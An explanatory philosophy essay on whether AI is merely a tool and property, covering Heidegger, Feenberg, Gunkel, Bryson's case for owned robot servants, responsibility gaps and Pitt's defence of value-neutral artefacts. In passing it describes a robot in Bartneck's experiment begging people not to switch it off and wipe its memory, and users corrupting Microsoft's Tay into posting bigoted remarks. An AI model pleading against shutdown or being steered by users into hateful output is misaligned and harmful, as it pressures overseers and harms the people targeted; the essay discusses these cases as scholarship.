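# AI as a tool and as property: can the view account for values, emergent behaviour and moral mediation?

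## What does it mean to say that AI is a tool that someone owns?

In the philosophy of technology, instrumentalism is the view that a technology is only a means to human ends. On this view, an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or a household robot belongs in the same category as a hammer. People make it, somebody owns it, and only people are responsible for what happens when it is used. Many people hold this view without having a name for it. Its critics, most of them philosophers of technology, grant that it suits hammers but argue that it fails for systems that learn from data.

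### The instrumental definition

The best-known statement of the view comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who did not accept it. *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) begins with two answers he thought everyone already knew, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. He wrote that the two belong together because setting ends and finding the means to them is a human activity. He called the pair the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology.

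Heidegger called this definition "uncannily correct", since it covers the radar station as well as the weather vane. But he distinguished the correct from the true. A correct statement identifies a real feature of its subject but may miss the subject's essence. He held that modern technology is essentially a way in which the world appears to people, as stock on call. Once engineers have dammed the Rhine for a power station, the river appears as a supplier of water power, though no single person decided that it should. He therefore called the merely instrumental definition "in principle untenable".

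This objection does little to support the claim that AI in particular no longer fits the definition. It applies to a power station as much as to a chatbot, and Heidegger considered even a jet airliner "completely unautonomous". A critic who accepts the definition for hammers but rejects it for chatbots needs an argument about what learning systems do.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), put the instrumental view in plainer terms. Instrumentalists regard technologies as tools that stand ready to serve their users' purposes, and they regard technology as "neutral", with no values of its own. He found four ideas packed into that word:

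- A tool is indifferent to the ends for which people use it.
- It is indifferent to politics, so that a steam turbine works as well under socialism as under capitalism.
- It rests on knowledge of cause and effect that holds in every society.
- People can judge it everywhere by the same standard, efficiency.

If all this were so, Feenberg noted, people would only have to decide whether to use a device and how much efficiency to give up for other goods, such as clean air or religious scruple, and nobody would need to argue about its design. He rejected the view partly for that reason, and held that modern technology embodies the values of a particular industrial civilisation, especially those of its elites. The outline of his *Tokyo Lectures on Continental Philosophy of Technology* calls instrumentalism a "spontaneous philosophy" of the West that starts from the premise that means and ends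 are independent of each other.

Engineering practice gives that starting point some support. In the usual picture of design, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, a client brings the needs and an engineer finds the best way to meet them, so the ends come from outside engineering. If a device does harm, people tend to blame the user rather than the device or its developers.

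Philosophers of science use the word "instrumentalism" for something else. *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (Feenberg, 2003) describes the philosophy of science as concerned with the truth of science and the validity of theories. An instrumentalist in that field treats a theory as a device for predicting observations, without claiming that its electrons or fields really exist. A person can hold either doctrine without the other, and only instrumentalism about technology matters for AI as a tool.

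### Five claims in one

Someone who says "it's just a tool" about an AI system usually means several things at once, which can be separated into five claims. The labels used here are new, and only the neutrality claim has an established name in the literature, where it is called the neutrality thesis or value-neutrality thesis.

- The neutrality claim: the artefact carries no values of its own, so only its use can be good or bad.
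- The control claim: people can trace what the system does to what its designers or users intended.
- The passivity claim: the system serves ends that its users already have and does not change those ends.
- The answerability claim: only people and their organisations answer for what the system does.
- The ownership claim: someone may rightly own the system, alter it, sell it and discard it, and nobody owes it anything for its own sake.

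A hammer satisfies all five so easily that nobody bothers to separate them. It can be used to build a cradle or a gallows. Its head goes where the carpenter swings it, and if the head flies off, an inspector can look for a worn handle or a manufacturing fault. The carpenter wanted the nail in the wood before she picked up the hammer. If she hits her neighbour with it, nobody blames the hammer, and she may sell it or throw it away when she no longer wants it.

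A chatbot is harder to classify because of how developers build it. A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. Instead of choosing these settings one by one, developers run a training procedure that adjusts them repeatedly until the program predicts text well. They then train it further towards the kind of answer they want. Developers choose the data and the procedure and test the result, but they do not write the individual replies.

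A man might ask such a chatbot whether he should move his ageing father into a care home. The reply has to give priority to something, perhaps the father's wishes, the son's exhaustion or the cost. If it gives priority to the same thing for every user, the neutrality claim is in some difficulty, unless its defender can show that the leaning belongs only to the developers and the writers of the training text, not to the program. Under the control claim, the defender must trace this reply to somebody's intention, even though nobody foresaw the question.

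The passivity claim concerns the son, who may have come for a list of care homes and left with a different idea of what he owes his father. The answerability claim implies that if the advice was reckless, the company that trained the model, the business that put it into an app and the son who followed it could be blamed, but the chatbot could not. The ownership claim implies that the company may retrain or delete the model, and may weigh the interests of customers and shareholders without considering what it owes the model.

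A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone can think that a handgun favours some uses over others, which contradicts the neutrality claim, and still hold that only the person who fires it is answerable for the shot. Neutrality, control and passivity describe what the artefact is like and what it does to its users. Answerability and ownership concern who should answer for it and what others may do with it, which observation cannot settle without some moral premise.

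### Agents, patients and owners

Two terms from moral philosophy help to distinguish answerability from ownership. A moral agent is a being that others can hold morally responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being to which others owe something for its own sake. A healthy adult is both. A newborn is a patient but not yet an agent, because people owe it a great deal but can't blame it for what it does. A hammer is neither, so if Ben smashes Ana's hammer, he wrongs Ana and not the hammer.

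Under the answerability claim, AI systems are not moral agents, and under the second half of the ownership claim, they are not moral patients either. Someone might accept one of these views and reject the other. For example, a philosopher who came to believe that some future system could suffer would have a reason to call it a patient, but might still think it no more to blame for its acts than an infant. Conversely, the law treats companies as persons that can owe damages, though few people think companies have feelings. The answerability claim allows for this because organisations consist of people who decide and pay.

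In *Mind the gap*, the American philosopher David Gunkel (2017) sets out two reasons instrumentalists have for refusing to blame the machine, before he criticises them. The first is that blaming a machine is a logical mistake, because it attributes agency to an object under human control. The second is moral, because blaming the machine lets people avoid responsibility. For example, a bank clerk who tells a customer that "the computer" made the error leaves nobody to answer for it. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this habit as using the computer as a scapegoat. The moral reason does not depend on the logical one, since even someone who doubted that designers fully control a learning system could still worry about giving the designers' employers this excuse.

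Ownership is a relation among people concerning a thing. If Ana owns a hammer, she may use, lend, paint or sell it, and other people must leave it alone unless she agrees. With a chatbot, these rights are usually divided among several parties. The developer typically holds the trained model (the file of numbers that training produced) and may alter or withdraw it. Another business may pay for permission to build the model into its own service. The user often has only a subscription.

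An owner's legal rights also leave a moral question open. Most dog owners think they owe their dogs something for the dogs' own sake, and in past centuries the law of many countries let people own other human beings. So the ownership claim is more than a legal one, because it includes the claims that owning the thing is right and that the thing is not a moral patient.

Gunkel's example of a borderline case is Jibo, a household robot. Its makers' 2014 advertisement showed a car, a house and a toothbrush as mere things, then a family photograph as what matters, and placed the robot somewhere in between. Gunkel argues that people respond to such machines socially, and that this blurs the line they usually draw between a "who" and a "what", but he does not conclude that Jibo was a moral patient. A defender of the ownership claim can accept the observation and reply that it concerns the psychology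 of buyers. Philosophers dispute whether buyers' responses can themselves create duties.

Gunkel uses the term "Instrumentalism 2.0" for the attempt to apply the old view unchanged to robots and learning systems. His main example is the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that people should build robots as servants that they own and remain fully responsible for.

### How the critique runs

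Critics of instrumentalism first dispute its claim that tools are neutral. A learning system takes its behaviour from data, and data that record unequal treatment can lead it to treat people unequally, regardless of who uses it or why. Critics call such a system value-laden, meaning that its design, training or material favours some values over others. Doubts about neutrality predate AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers of technology reject the neutrality thesis, because designers build artefacts for certain goals, which makes other goals harder to achieve with them. A minority, of whom Joseph Pitt is the best known, maintains that only people have values.

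Critics of the control claim point to emergent behaviour, which arises from training, scale or interaction and which no designer individually specified. The control claim dates back at least to the nineteenth century, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Gunkel's counterexample is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo learned from records of expert human games and then from games against itself. One of its creators, Thore Graepel, said that the team had no idea what moves it would come up with. The team did intend it to win, however, so the example shows a program making moves its designers didn't plan in pursuit of an aim they had set.

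Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in the same year, is a harder case for the control claim. It learned from conversations on social media, and some users set out to corrupt it. It posted bigoted remarks that its designers had not wanted, and Microsoft took it offline.

Deborah Johnson, whose textbook did much to define computer ethics, defended a more careful form of the human-centred view. She argued in 2006 that a computer system is a moral entity but not a moral agent. She described a "triad of intentionality" behind what a computer does, made up of the designer's, the user's and the system's own, which lies in how it functions. This fits an approach that studies sociotechnical systems, which combine devices, people and rules, as civil aviation combines aircraft, crews and regulations. On this approach, technology can matter morally because of its place in the whole system. Yet Johnson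 held that computers, however independently they come to behave, will remain products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. On her view, designers who release a system whose behaviour they cannot foresee are responsible for the risk they take.

Critics answer that this still makes the control claim, but in a larger setting. A learning system may acquire dispositions that nobody intended to give it, and critics think that attributing all of them to human risk-taking overlooks what the system itself contributes. Johnson's defenders can reply that "product of human decisions" never meant that people foresaw every detail. The two sides then disagree about how close a link to intention the control claim requires.

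Critics object to the passivity claim by pointing to moral mediation, the way a technology shapes what people perceive, choose and count as their responsibility. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has developed the idea furthest. Feenberg gives the example of fast food. It feeds people efficiently, but families who rely on it may lose the shared evening meal. Someone who calls it simply a better means of eating has already decided that eating is a matter of taking in calories, so the end has changed along with the means. Feenberg adds that nobody claims fast food by itself causes the decline of the traditional family. Critics of instrumentalism expect a similar but stronger effect from systems that talk with their users and advise them.

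The critics conclude from these objections that an AI system is neither a neutral instrument nor a moral agent on a par with a human being. Gunkel warns that it would go too far to treat AlphaGo or Tay as a moral agent solely accountable for what it does. He observes that AlphaGo could not answer questions about its own moves, so its programmers had to. He also keeps the instrumental view for lawn mowers, corkscrews and telephones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against conflating three ideas: that technologies carry values, that they shape what people do, and that they meet the criteria for moral agency.

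The objections therefore bear directly on neutrality, control and passivity, but what they imply for answerability and ownership depends on the grounds for those two claims. If people answer for their tools because they control them, a loss of control threatens to leave a responsibility gap, Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for cases in which someone should answer for a harm but no one had the knowledge or control that blame requires. If people answer for a system because they chose to build and release it, the same loss of control may matter much less. A critic who thinks that bias, surprise or influence over users makes a system unfit to be property has to explain why, given that people already own things with each of those features. A defender has to explain what makes a thing fit to be property, if not being neutral, obedient and inert. Can someone give up neutrality, control and passivity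 and still hold that AI is a thing people own and must answer for?

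## What is the case for treating AI as property?

The best-known defence of owning AI systems comes from Joanna Bryson, Gunkel's main example of Instrumentalism 2.0. Bryson (2010) argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that companies should build and sell robots as slaves, not companions, and that the law should also regard them as slaves. She defined a robot as any artificial thing in the real world that turns perception into action. A program that listens and talks to someone meets this definition, so her argument covers chatbots as well as machines with wheels or legs.

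The title caused trouble because a slave is normally a person whom somebody owns, whereas Bryson explains in the chapter that she meant "servants you own". In a later blog post, she wrote that she had taken it for granted that nobody may enslave a human being, and had thought the phrase plainly implied that robots are not human. She stopped using it in talks once she realised that the word "slave" always evokes the history of human slavery.

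### The argument step by step

The chapter makes four main claims:

- Having servants is good and useful, provided that nobody is dehumanised.
- A robot can be a servant without being a person.
- It is right and natural for people to own robots.
- It would be wrong to let people think that their robots are persons.

She adds that it would also be wrong to build robots to which people owed personhood. Together with the reasons she gives in the chapter and the blog post, these claims yield the following argument:

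1. Robots exist only because people decide to make them, and people determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by choosing how they learn.
2. People own what they manufacture, so they will own robots.
3. Nobody should own a being that has the moral claims of a person.
4. Builders can make useful robots that have no such claims.
5. When people mistake robots for persons, they waste time and attention on them, and organisations find it easier to escape blame.
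6. Therefore builders should make only robots to which owners owe nothing, and should make it plain that these robots are not persons.
7. Therefore people may own such robots as servants, and people must answer for what the robots do.

Many of Bryson's critics share premise 3. People who think that a machine might have moral claims usually conclude that nobody should own it. Bryson concludes that nobody should make it, because she regards premise 2 as a political and economic reality that moral argument won't change. She applies this reasoning to the artificial people in the film *Blade Runner*, whom she regards as modified clones. She writes that they would inherit the difficulties that apes have with subordination, and that owning them would be unethical. So her argument does not justify owning whatever a company produces. If a builder made a being with moral claims anyway, under premise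 3 it would be wrong for anyone to own it.

Bryson presents her case as a search for the correct metaphor for robots, and she uses "correct" in two senses. A metaphor can be accurate, in that it describes what builders are producing, or appropriate, in that it guides what they should build and how they should sell it. People have to find out what a natural thing such as a horse is like before they can decide how to treat it, but builders can also change what robots are like, so a metaphor that starts as a recommendation can become a true description. Readers may move too quickly from "robots should be mere servants" to "the robots on sale are mere servants", which depends on whether builders followed the recommendation.

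Bryson offers another metaphor, the extended mind, for people who dislike the idea of any servant. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a person's thinking can extend into the devices they rely on. Bryson suggests that a robot could count as an extension of its user if it takes all its goals from that user.

### The costs of mistaking machines for persons

Bryson argues against erring on the side of generosity towards machines, because that generosity also does harm, and the harm falls on other people. She attributes the opposing view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that trivialising a sentient being is so bad a mistake that people should grant the rights of agency to anything that seems to act intentionally.

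Some of these harms fall on individuals. People have limited time and attention for forming relationships, and Bryson fears that they will give more and more of both to substitutes. A robot is a tempting companion because it is predictable and carries little risk. Its owner can delete an embarrassing moment from its memory or turn it off at bedtime. To measure the harm, Bryson would count the time and money a robot takes and what its owner gives up for it, then ask whether the benefit outweighs the loss to the owner and to anyone the owner neglects.

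She concedes that a robot may sometimes do more good than harm. Isolated elderly people are healthier with a dog, and a machine might help some of them in the same way. Her evidence for a general loss is weak. She cites the political scientist Robert Putnam on the decline of social life in the twentieth century, but her suggestion that radio, television and computer games probably explain it is conjecture.

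Bryson's case about organisations is stronger. She gives the example of an unstaffed railway station, where the ticket machines may work well and offer more languages than a rural clerk could. But if the train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find the passenger a taxi to the airport. The company has saved a wage and lowered the standard of service people hold it responsible for. Bryson expects armies that describe a robot as making ethical decisions to lower the standard they are held to in the same way. She writes that blaming the robot would be like blaming only the privates for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, when the chain of command had created the conditions they worked in. She wants the ordinary rule for tools to apply, under which the operator is at fault for misuse and the manufacturer for a badly made product.

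A later survey suggests that one of these worries could be justified without the other. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock, yet rated a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software as about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People can apparently blame a machine without believing that it feels anything, so an organisation could use one as an excuse without persuading anyone that it has feelings. The ratings give less support to the fear that owners will mistake their machines for feeling companions, although survey answers may be a poor guide to how people treat machines in private.

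### The builders' duty

Bryson holds that owners should have no obligations to their robots beyond the common decency that applies to any artefact, and she makes builders responsible for keeping it so. Builders are "obliged to make robots that robot owners have no ethical obligations to". She turns this duty into design rules:

- The robot should continuously back up its memory to another site.
- Its body should be mass-produced and easy to exchange.
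- It should not look human if builders can avoid it.
- Owners should have access to its program as well as to its social interface, so that they can form a less human picture of how it works.
- Builders should not make it capable of suffering, and owners should know that it does not suffer.

Bryson says that people have obligations regarding robots but not to them. In her example of a burning building, nobody should hesitate to save a human being rather than a robot. If the robot's memories are safe elsewhere, the owner can load them into a new body and lose very little. A robot that was also a unique work of art would deserve the care that people give to other works of art.

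The rules deal with different kinds of harm. A backup protects against loss, so it addresses the worry that destroying a robot would be like killing someone. But if a robot could suffer, copying its memories would not make the suffering less bad, and might mean that two robots suffered. The argument therefore depends heavily on the last rule, and on premise 4, which assumes that builders can follow it.

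Bryson thinks that builders can easily avoid making robots that suffer. She writes that a robot cannot mind being frustrated unless someone programs it to treat frustration as distressing and not merely as a planning problem. She adds that making a robot suffer is probably not technically plausible, and cites Dennett's 1978 essay on why nobody can make a computer that feels pain. But Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, reads the essay as concluding that nobody can build such a computer because nobody can decide what pain is. If that is right, builders would also struggle to justify a promise that a robot feels no pain, since they could not say exactly what they had left out. This matters little for a dishwasher, but it would matter for a machine that resembled an animal in many of the ways that people think relevant to pain.

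### Moral status as a choice

Six years later, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) gave the duty a more general foundation. She argued that people decide, rather than discover, whether AI systems are moral agents or patients. People design machines, and they also design their moral systems, through law, custom and argument. They therefore choose both what status to give machines and what sort of machines to build. She did not deny that a society could treat a machine as a patient. Societies already protect particular books and flags. But she asked whether experts should recommend treating machines as patients, and who would benefit.

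To answer it, she assumed only that a moral system should be coherent and that people should change existing norms as little as possible. She then compared the benefits and harms for humans and for the machines. For humans, she thought the main benefit of creating machines with moral status would be that it flattered their makers, though she allowed that granting the status might one day also be a simpler way to control very complex intelligence. The harm would be that it gave those who sell or operate AI systems an excuse to avoid responsibility. For the machines, she saw no harm in leaving out suffering and the longing for status, since a being that nobody builds loses nothing, unless one grants rights to the unbuilt. She described AI systems as "second-order moral patients", because builders consider their welfare when deciding what to make, so that the finished machine has no welfare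 to protect.

The claim about machines is easier to defend than the claim about morality. Bryson writes that it is better to think of moral systems as evolving along with societies. People tend instead to see the end of legal slavery as the correction of an earlier mistake. A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, will reply that slavery wronged the slaves before any society admitted it. On this view, a society's choice to recognise someone as a moral patient does not determine whether they are one. The realist can still accept the builders' duty. If a property such as the capacity to suffer gives a being moral claims, builders who can control whether a machine has that property can also control whether it has those claims.

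Bryson's main conclusion was that making AI systems into moral agents or patients would be an intentional and avoidable act. She also concluded that avoiding it would be the most ethical choice, but called this open to debate. She saw no evidence for the theory that strong AI may be impossible without pain and social striving, but said that if someone proved it, people should stop and work out how much moral status to permit before going on.

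### Which of the five claims does she need?

Bryson plainly asserts both the answerability claim and the ownership claim. On her version of the ownership claim, owners owe a machine nothing only if its builder has built it properly.

Bryson asserts the control claim in a weak form. In the 2010 chapter, she argued that people determine what robots do even when they only specify how the robots acquire their intelligence. In 2016 she added that designers remain responsible when a complex system has unexpected effects. She noted that nobody charges a man with murder if his dog or car kills a child, but he may have to answer for negligence or manslaughter. So her answerability claim requires only that people chose to make and release the system, whether or not they foresaw what it would do.

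Bryson also claims that people owe AI systems nothing. To promise owners this, a builder has to know that the machine lacks the features that would give it moral claims. That is easy if such features appear only when a programmer writes them in, as Bryson assumed in 2010. But a large language model acquires its dispositions in training, so its developers would need some way to check for such features. Loss of control is therefore a more serious problem for this claim than for her claim that people must answer for AI systems.

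She rejects the passivity claim as a description of existing machines. The 2010 chapter points out that digital agents can create or destroy opinions and reputations, and its argument about wasted attention depends on robots changing their owners' lives. But she wants builders to aim for something like passivity by making machines whose goals all come from their users.

Bryson's argument does not need the neutrality claim, which none of its seven steps mentions. If a company sold a hiring program that favoured men, the program would still be something that people had made and owned, and its bias would be a further reason to hold the company responsible. Bryson has never had much reason to think such systems neutral, and she later co-wrote a study that found human prejudices in word data. Gunkel nonetheless associates her with the neutrality claim by grouping her with the instrumental theory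 of technology, which he describes partly in terms of neutrality.

### Would developer liability hold back innovation?

Gunkel grants that Bryson's approach is clear and fits existing law on product liability and professional malpractice, but he raises two problems with it. One is that holding developers responsible for the unintended behaviour of learning systems might make them too cautious. He suggests that if Microsoft's engineers had expected to be held responsible for the chatbot Tay's hate speech, they or the company's lawyers might have hesitated to release it.

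He immediately concedes that this could be good, since drug makers and transport companies already have to test their products for safety. This concession greatly weakens his objection. To restore its force, he would have to show that the liability would prevent more good than harm, and he estimates neither. If the developer does not cover the losses a harmful product causes, those losses fall on the people it harmed or on the public.

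The objection also bears more on policy than on the claim about who is answerable. Someone could believe that only people answer for what AI systems do and still want the law to be lenient with developers, for example by capping damages or excusing those who tested carefully. Bryson also does not demand that developers pay for every harm regardless of fault. Her examples of a negligent dog owner and a manufacturer of faulty goods leave room to ask how careful each had been.

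Gunkel's other example comes from US road safety rules. In February 2016 the regulator told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system, not any passenger, as the "driver" of its planned car, because no passenger would be able to drive it. Gunkel takes this to show that insisting on a human driver would have been inaccurate and would have made rules harder to write. But Bryson could accept the regulator's decision without changing her position, because a regulator can call software the driver when deciding which rules apply to steering and braking, and still make the manufacturer pay for a crash.

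### Would owning sociable machines harm people?

Gunkel's other problem concerns robots that companies design to be sociable, such as Jibo. Its creator, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, described a sociable robot as one that people can relate to and empathise with, and said that dealing with it is like dealing with another person. A builder who followed Bryson's rules would avoid much of this problem. But where people do respond to a machine socially, Gunkel worries that treating it as a mere possession may damage how they treat each other.

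Gunkel borrows the reasoning from Immanuel Kant, who held that people have only indirect duties to animals. On this view, cruelty to a dog is wrong because of its effect on other people and on society, not because of what the dog feels. Gunkel thinks the same could hold for robots that feel nothing. In 2012, the researcher Kate Darling similarly suggested that, since many people already feel strongly about robot "abuse", society might come to disapprove of treating a robot companion in ways it would not allow for a pet.

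There is good evidence that people respond to machines in this way. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and battlefield promotions to the Packbot robots that served with their units. Some risked their lives to protect the robots and mourned those that were destroyed. Gunkel also describes an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had people work with a robot and then asked them to switch it off and wipe its memory. The robot begged them not to, and many hesitated considerably, even though its software was no more sophisticated than a basic chatbot's.

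But the argument also requires that using or discarding such machines makes people treat one another worse, and Gunkel offers no evidence for that step. The soldiers are an awkward example for him because the army owned the Packbots, and the soldiers' attachment to them, not the army's ownership, put the soldiers in danger. A soldier who risks his life for a replaceable machine makes the mistake that Bryson's burning-building example is meant to illustrate.

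Even if the missing evidence were found, it would not show that people owe robots anything for the robots' own sake. Kant's argument restricts what people may do to animals, but for the sake of other people. Applied to robots, it might justify a law against torturing lifelike ones in public, much as planning rules stop owners from demolishing historic houses. Such a law would limit owners' rights without making robots moral patients, which fits Bryson's remark about obligations regarding robots but not to them.

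Bryson has answered the objection more than once. In 2016 she pointed to the *Principles of Robotics*, which she had helped write for a British research council in 2011. Under these principles, builders should not use a deceptive appearance to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. She expected people to go on enjoying such machines as they enjoy characters in novels, with real feelings but fully aware that nobody is there. Bryson (2021) wrote *Why AI is amoral, and artefacts can’t consent* while preparing to give evidence to British parliamentarians alongside Gunkel. In it she noted that nobody demands rights for search engines, grammar checkers or factory robots. If people could not help identifying with some other machine, she wrote, they could ban it, or protect it as they protect works of art.

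Bryson's reply is weakest on transparency. Gunkel cites experiments in which people felt for robots regardless of what they knew about them, so telling owners the truth may not change their reactions much. Bryson can accept this as long as the reactions do no harm, but then she too needs evidence about what happens to people who live with such machines. Until there is such evidence, the objection gives a stronger reason to regulate how companies design sociable robots than to regulate how owners treat them.

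### Bryson on language models

In recent work, Bryson keeps the claims about ownership and answerability but no longer treats AI as simply a tool. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, write that AI systems "are not mere tools". A tool, in the sense they take from Heidegger, has a definite purpose and gets its meaning from the person who applies it to a problem. They think current AI systems fit this description badly, because a few global companies supply them for almost any task and increasingly let them act without a human instructing them at each step.

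They nonetheless assign all responsibility to human beings. They argue that responsibility depends on rewards and penalties, and so requires someone whom penalties can reliably deter. A civil servant cares about her rank, income and liberty, and cannot simply stop caring. Developers can make an AI system respond to incentives, but they, its operators or an attacker can just as easily remove that response. Deleting a misbehaving program is therefore a way of removing faulty software, not a punishment. This argument avoids any dispute about consciousness, but it supports only the claim that AI systems are not moral agents. Penalties cannot deter newborns either, and newborns are still moral patients.

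Some philosophers hold that a being's status as a moral patient depends on how people relate to it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that a company could then buy that status for its product with enough advertising. They prefer to regard AI in a government office as part of the institution's structure, like its procedures and filing system, which extend what officials can do but are not themselves blamed. They warn that officials may trust the AI's output too readily and that it may favour its provider's interests, so their position does not assume that AI is passive or neutral.

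In her May 2026 keynote talk, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) applied the same approach to chatbots that people treat as friends. She described the "friend" as a model derived from human culture, a layer of trained restrictions, and a memory specific to each user, all repeated for two billion people. She called such a friend "by no means autonomous" and described AI as a corporate output that companies often use to blur accountability. In the published abstract, she expressed horror that ordinary users were giving unvalidated systems control of passwords and credit cards.

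The builders' duty also appears in the talk, where one slide groups "badly designed AI (e.g. no autosave)" with animals, as things that are unique and vulnerable but cannot know or carry out the law. Welfare is apparently the proper concern for that group. This confirms that, for her, AI's status as property depends on good design. Chatbots satisfy some of her rules better than others. A developer can easily keep copies of a model and of its users' histories, but selling a chatbot as a friend goes against her advice not to make AI humanlike.

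In a blog post from the same month, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) described the 2010 chapter as early work that she and others had since improved. She maintained that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer. She also called foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on, "corporate infrastructure".

Under that description, the servant has a different master. In the 2010 chapter, Bryson imagined a household that owned its robot and could inspect its program, so the robot served the household's goals. Someone who talks to a chatbot today usually neither owns the model nor can inspect it. If AI systems extend the goals of their owners, as Bryson argued, then a chatbot extends the goals of the company that runs it, which may differ from those of the person confiding in it.

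## Can an artefact carry values at all?

Bryson's argument for owning AI does not depend on the neutrality claim, but many people who call AI a tool do rely on it, and most of them think it too obvious to need an argument. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reports that Noam Chomsky, for example, compared technology to a hammer. The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014) gives the fullest defence in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. If he is right, no artefact can carry values, so nobody needs to examine particular AI systems to know that they carry none.

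An invented case helps to compare Pitt with his critics. A delivery company receives two thousand applications for forty jobs and buys a program to rank them. The developer trained the program on the company's records of whom its managers hired over the past ten years. The program learned to mark down anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Nobody asked for this, and nobody at either company knows about it. Most of the people it hurts stopped work to look after a child or a sick parent.

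### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. Someone who values safety prefers a world with fewer accidents and acts to bring it about. He adds that a definition must not rule out artefacts having values from the start, since that would settle the question in his favour without argument. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, think he breaks his own rule, because an endorsement that motivates action is a state of mind, and artefacts have no minds.

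Pitt's main argument is that an artefact would carry too many values. Every human decision involves values, and an artefact results from many decisions by many people, so it would take on many values, some of them conflicting. Users add more. At Virginia Tech, Pitt's own university, the president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige and the players may see it as a step towards a professional career, while others think it has no place at a university. Some people see an F-16 fighter as a weapon, and others see it as a marvel of engineering. Pitt holds that singling out any one of these as the artefact's own value is arbitrary.

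He also asks where in the artefact the value is. Anyone can check a bridge's weight, height and colour, but nobody can say what a value would look like or how to find one among the bricks.

Finally, he suspects that people who find values in things want to blame the things. His title comes from a slogan of the American gun lobby, which he endorses: a gun does not make anybody do anything, and the person who fires it has chosen to. The French sociologist Bruno Latour drew the opposite lesson from guns. Questioning motives is a weak argument for neutrality, because a claim can be true even if people make it for bad reasons. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), points out that claims of neutrality can also serve as an excuse, since arms dealers escape blame by saying that they only supply neutral tools. At Nuremberg, Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister,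 presented his work as merely technical.

Pitt also has a weaker thesis, which he says is the one he is mainly defending. He argues that even if it makes sense to say that artefacts embody human values, so many values are involved that the statement tells us nothing significant. He draws on Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that scientists cannot decide how much evidence is enough without weighing the consequences of being wrong. Miller illustrates this with engineers who must choose between a proven way of casting concrete ceilings and a much cheaper new one. To decide how sure they need to be that the new method is safe, they have to weigh safety against cost. The ceiling reflects their judgement, but every other product of a human decision reflects a similar one, so Pitt concludes that calling the ceiling value-laden adds nothing.

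He could say the same about the ranking program. The managers and developers had values, but nobody would find a dislike of carers by reading through the program's many numerical settings.

### The overpasses on Long Island

In the best-known example in this debate, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the New York planner Robert Moses had built the overpasses across the Long Island parkways unusually low so that buses could not pass under them. People without cars, many of them poor or black, had trouble reaching the public beaches. A law that kept them out would probably have met opposition, but few people noticed the height of a bridge. Winner thought that these particular overpasses, rather than overpasses in general, were racist because of how Moses had built them.

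Pitt accepts for the sake of argument that Moses had these intentions. He imagines a drawing of one of the overpasses and asks his opponents to point to the value in it. They might point to the clearance figure, but that is a distance, and the drawing contains many other figures, such as the depth of the roadbed. He sees no principled way to treat one of them as a prejudice and the rest as engineering. In his view, the racism was in Moses. He adds that if a manufacturer had started selling lower buses, the same bridges would have kept nobody out.

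The point about lower buses shows that a bridge's effect depends on its surroundings, which his critics accept. Miller writes that a gun floating in outer space is neutral, since there is nobody there for it to harm. He holds that a gun on Earth can still carry a value, just as a lock can keep people out even though it would not stop someone with the key.

Other scholars have disputed Winner's facts. In 1999 Bernward Joerges challenged the evidence, which came from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper counted the story among the urban legends of their field. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, suggest that readers can still treat the story as a thought experiment. Heyndels explains that this is legitimate because Pitt claims that artefacts cannot embody values, so a merely possible counterexample would refute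 him. But an invented bridge cannot show that any real bridge carries a value, and it will not persuade Pitt, who has already granted the story and still places the value in Moses. Pitt and his critics disagree about what must be true of a thing for it to count as carrying a value, and each critic sets a different condition.

### Designing for a value

Pitt's essay appeared in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, whose editors, Kroes and Verbeek, describe the obstacle his critics face. They say that traditional ethics judges only agents and their actions, so even calling a gun neutral is a kind of mistake. One way round this is to argue that an artefact is more than a piece of matter because people make it for a purpose. If that purpose is part of what makes it the artefact it is, the artefact may also carry its makers' values.

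Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes developed this idea in the same collection. They compare a knife with a sea dike. A knife cuts, and whether cutting serves a good end is a separate matter. A sea dike protects people from floods, and it is hard to separate that function from the value of safety. They do not claim that a dike would be good in a world without people. They call the value extrinsic, because it depends on how the dike relates to people, but also final, because people want safety for its own sake. As Costa and Andrade quote them, an artefact embodies a value of this kind when it meets two conditions:

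- The properties that its designers gave it can achieve the value or contribute to it, in appropriate circumstances.
- The designers designed it for that value.

Designers can intend a value without managing to build it in, and a device that embodies safety may still fail to keep anyone safe if people misuse it.

The second condition also answers the complaint about too many values. The labourers who built the dike may have wanted wages, and the minister who paid for it may have wanted votes, but the dike's function is to keep out the sea. Costa and Andrade argue that an artefact's function singles out one purpose from its makers' many motives, so the choice is not arbitrary.

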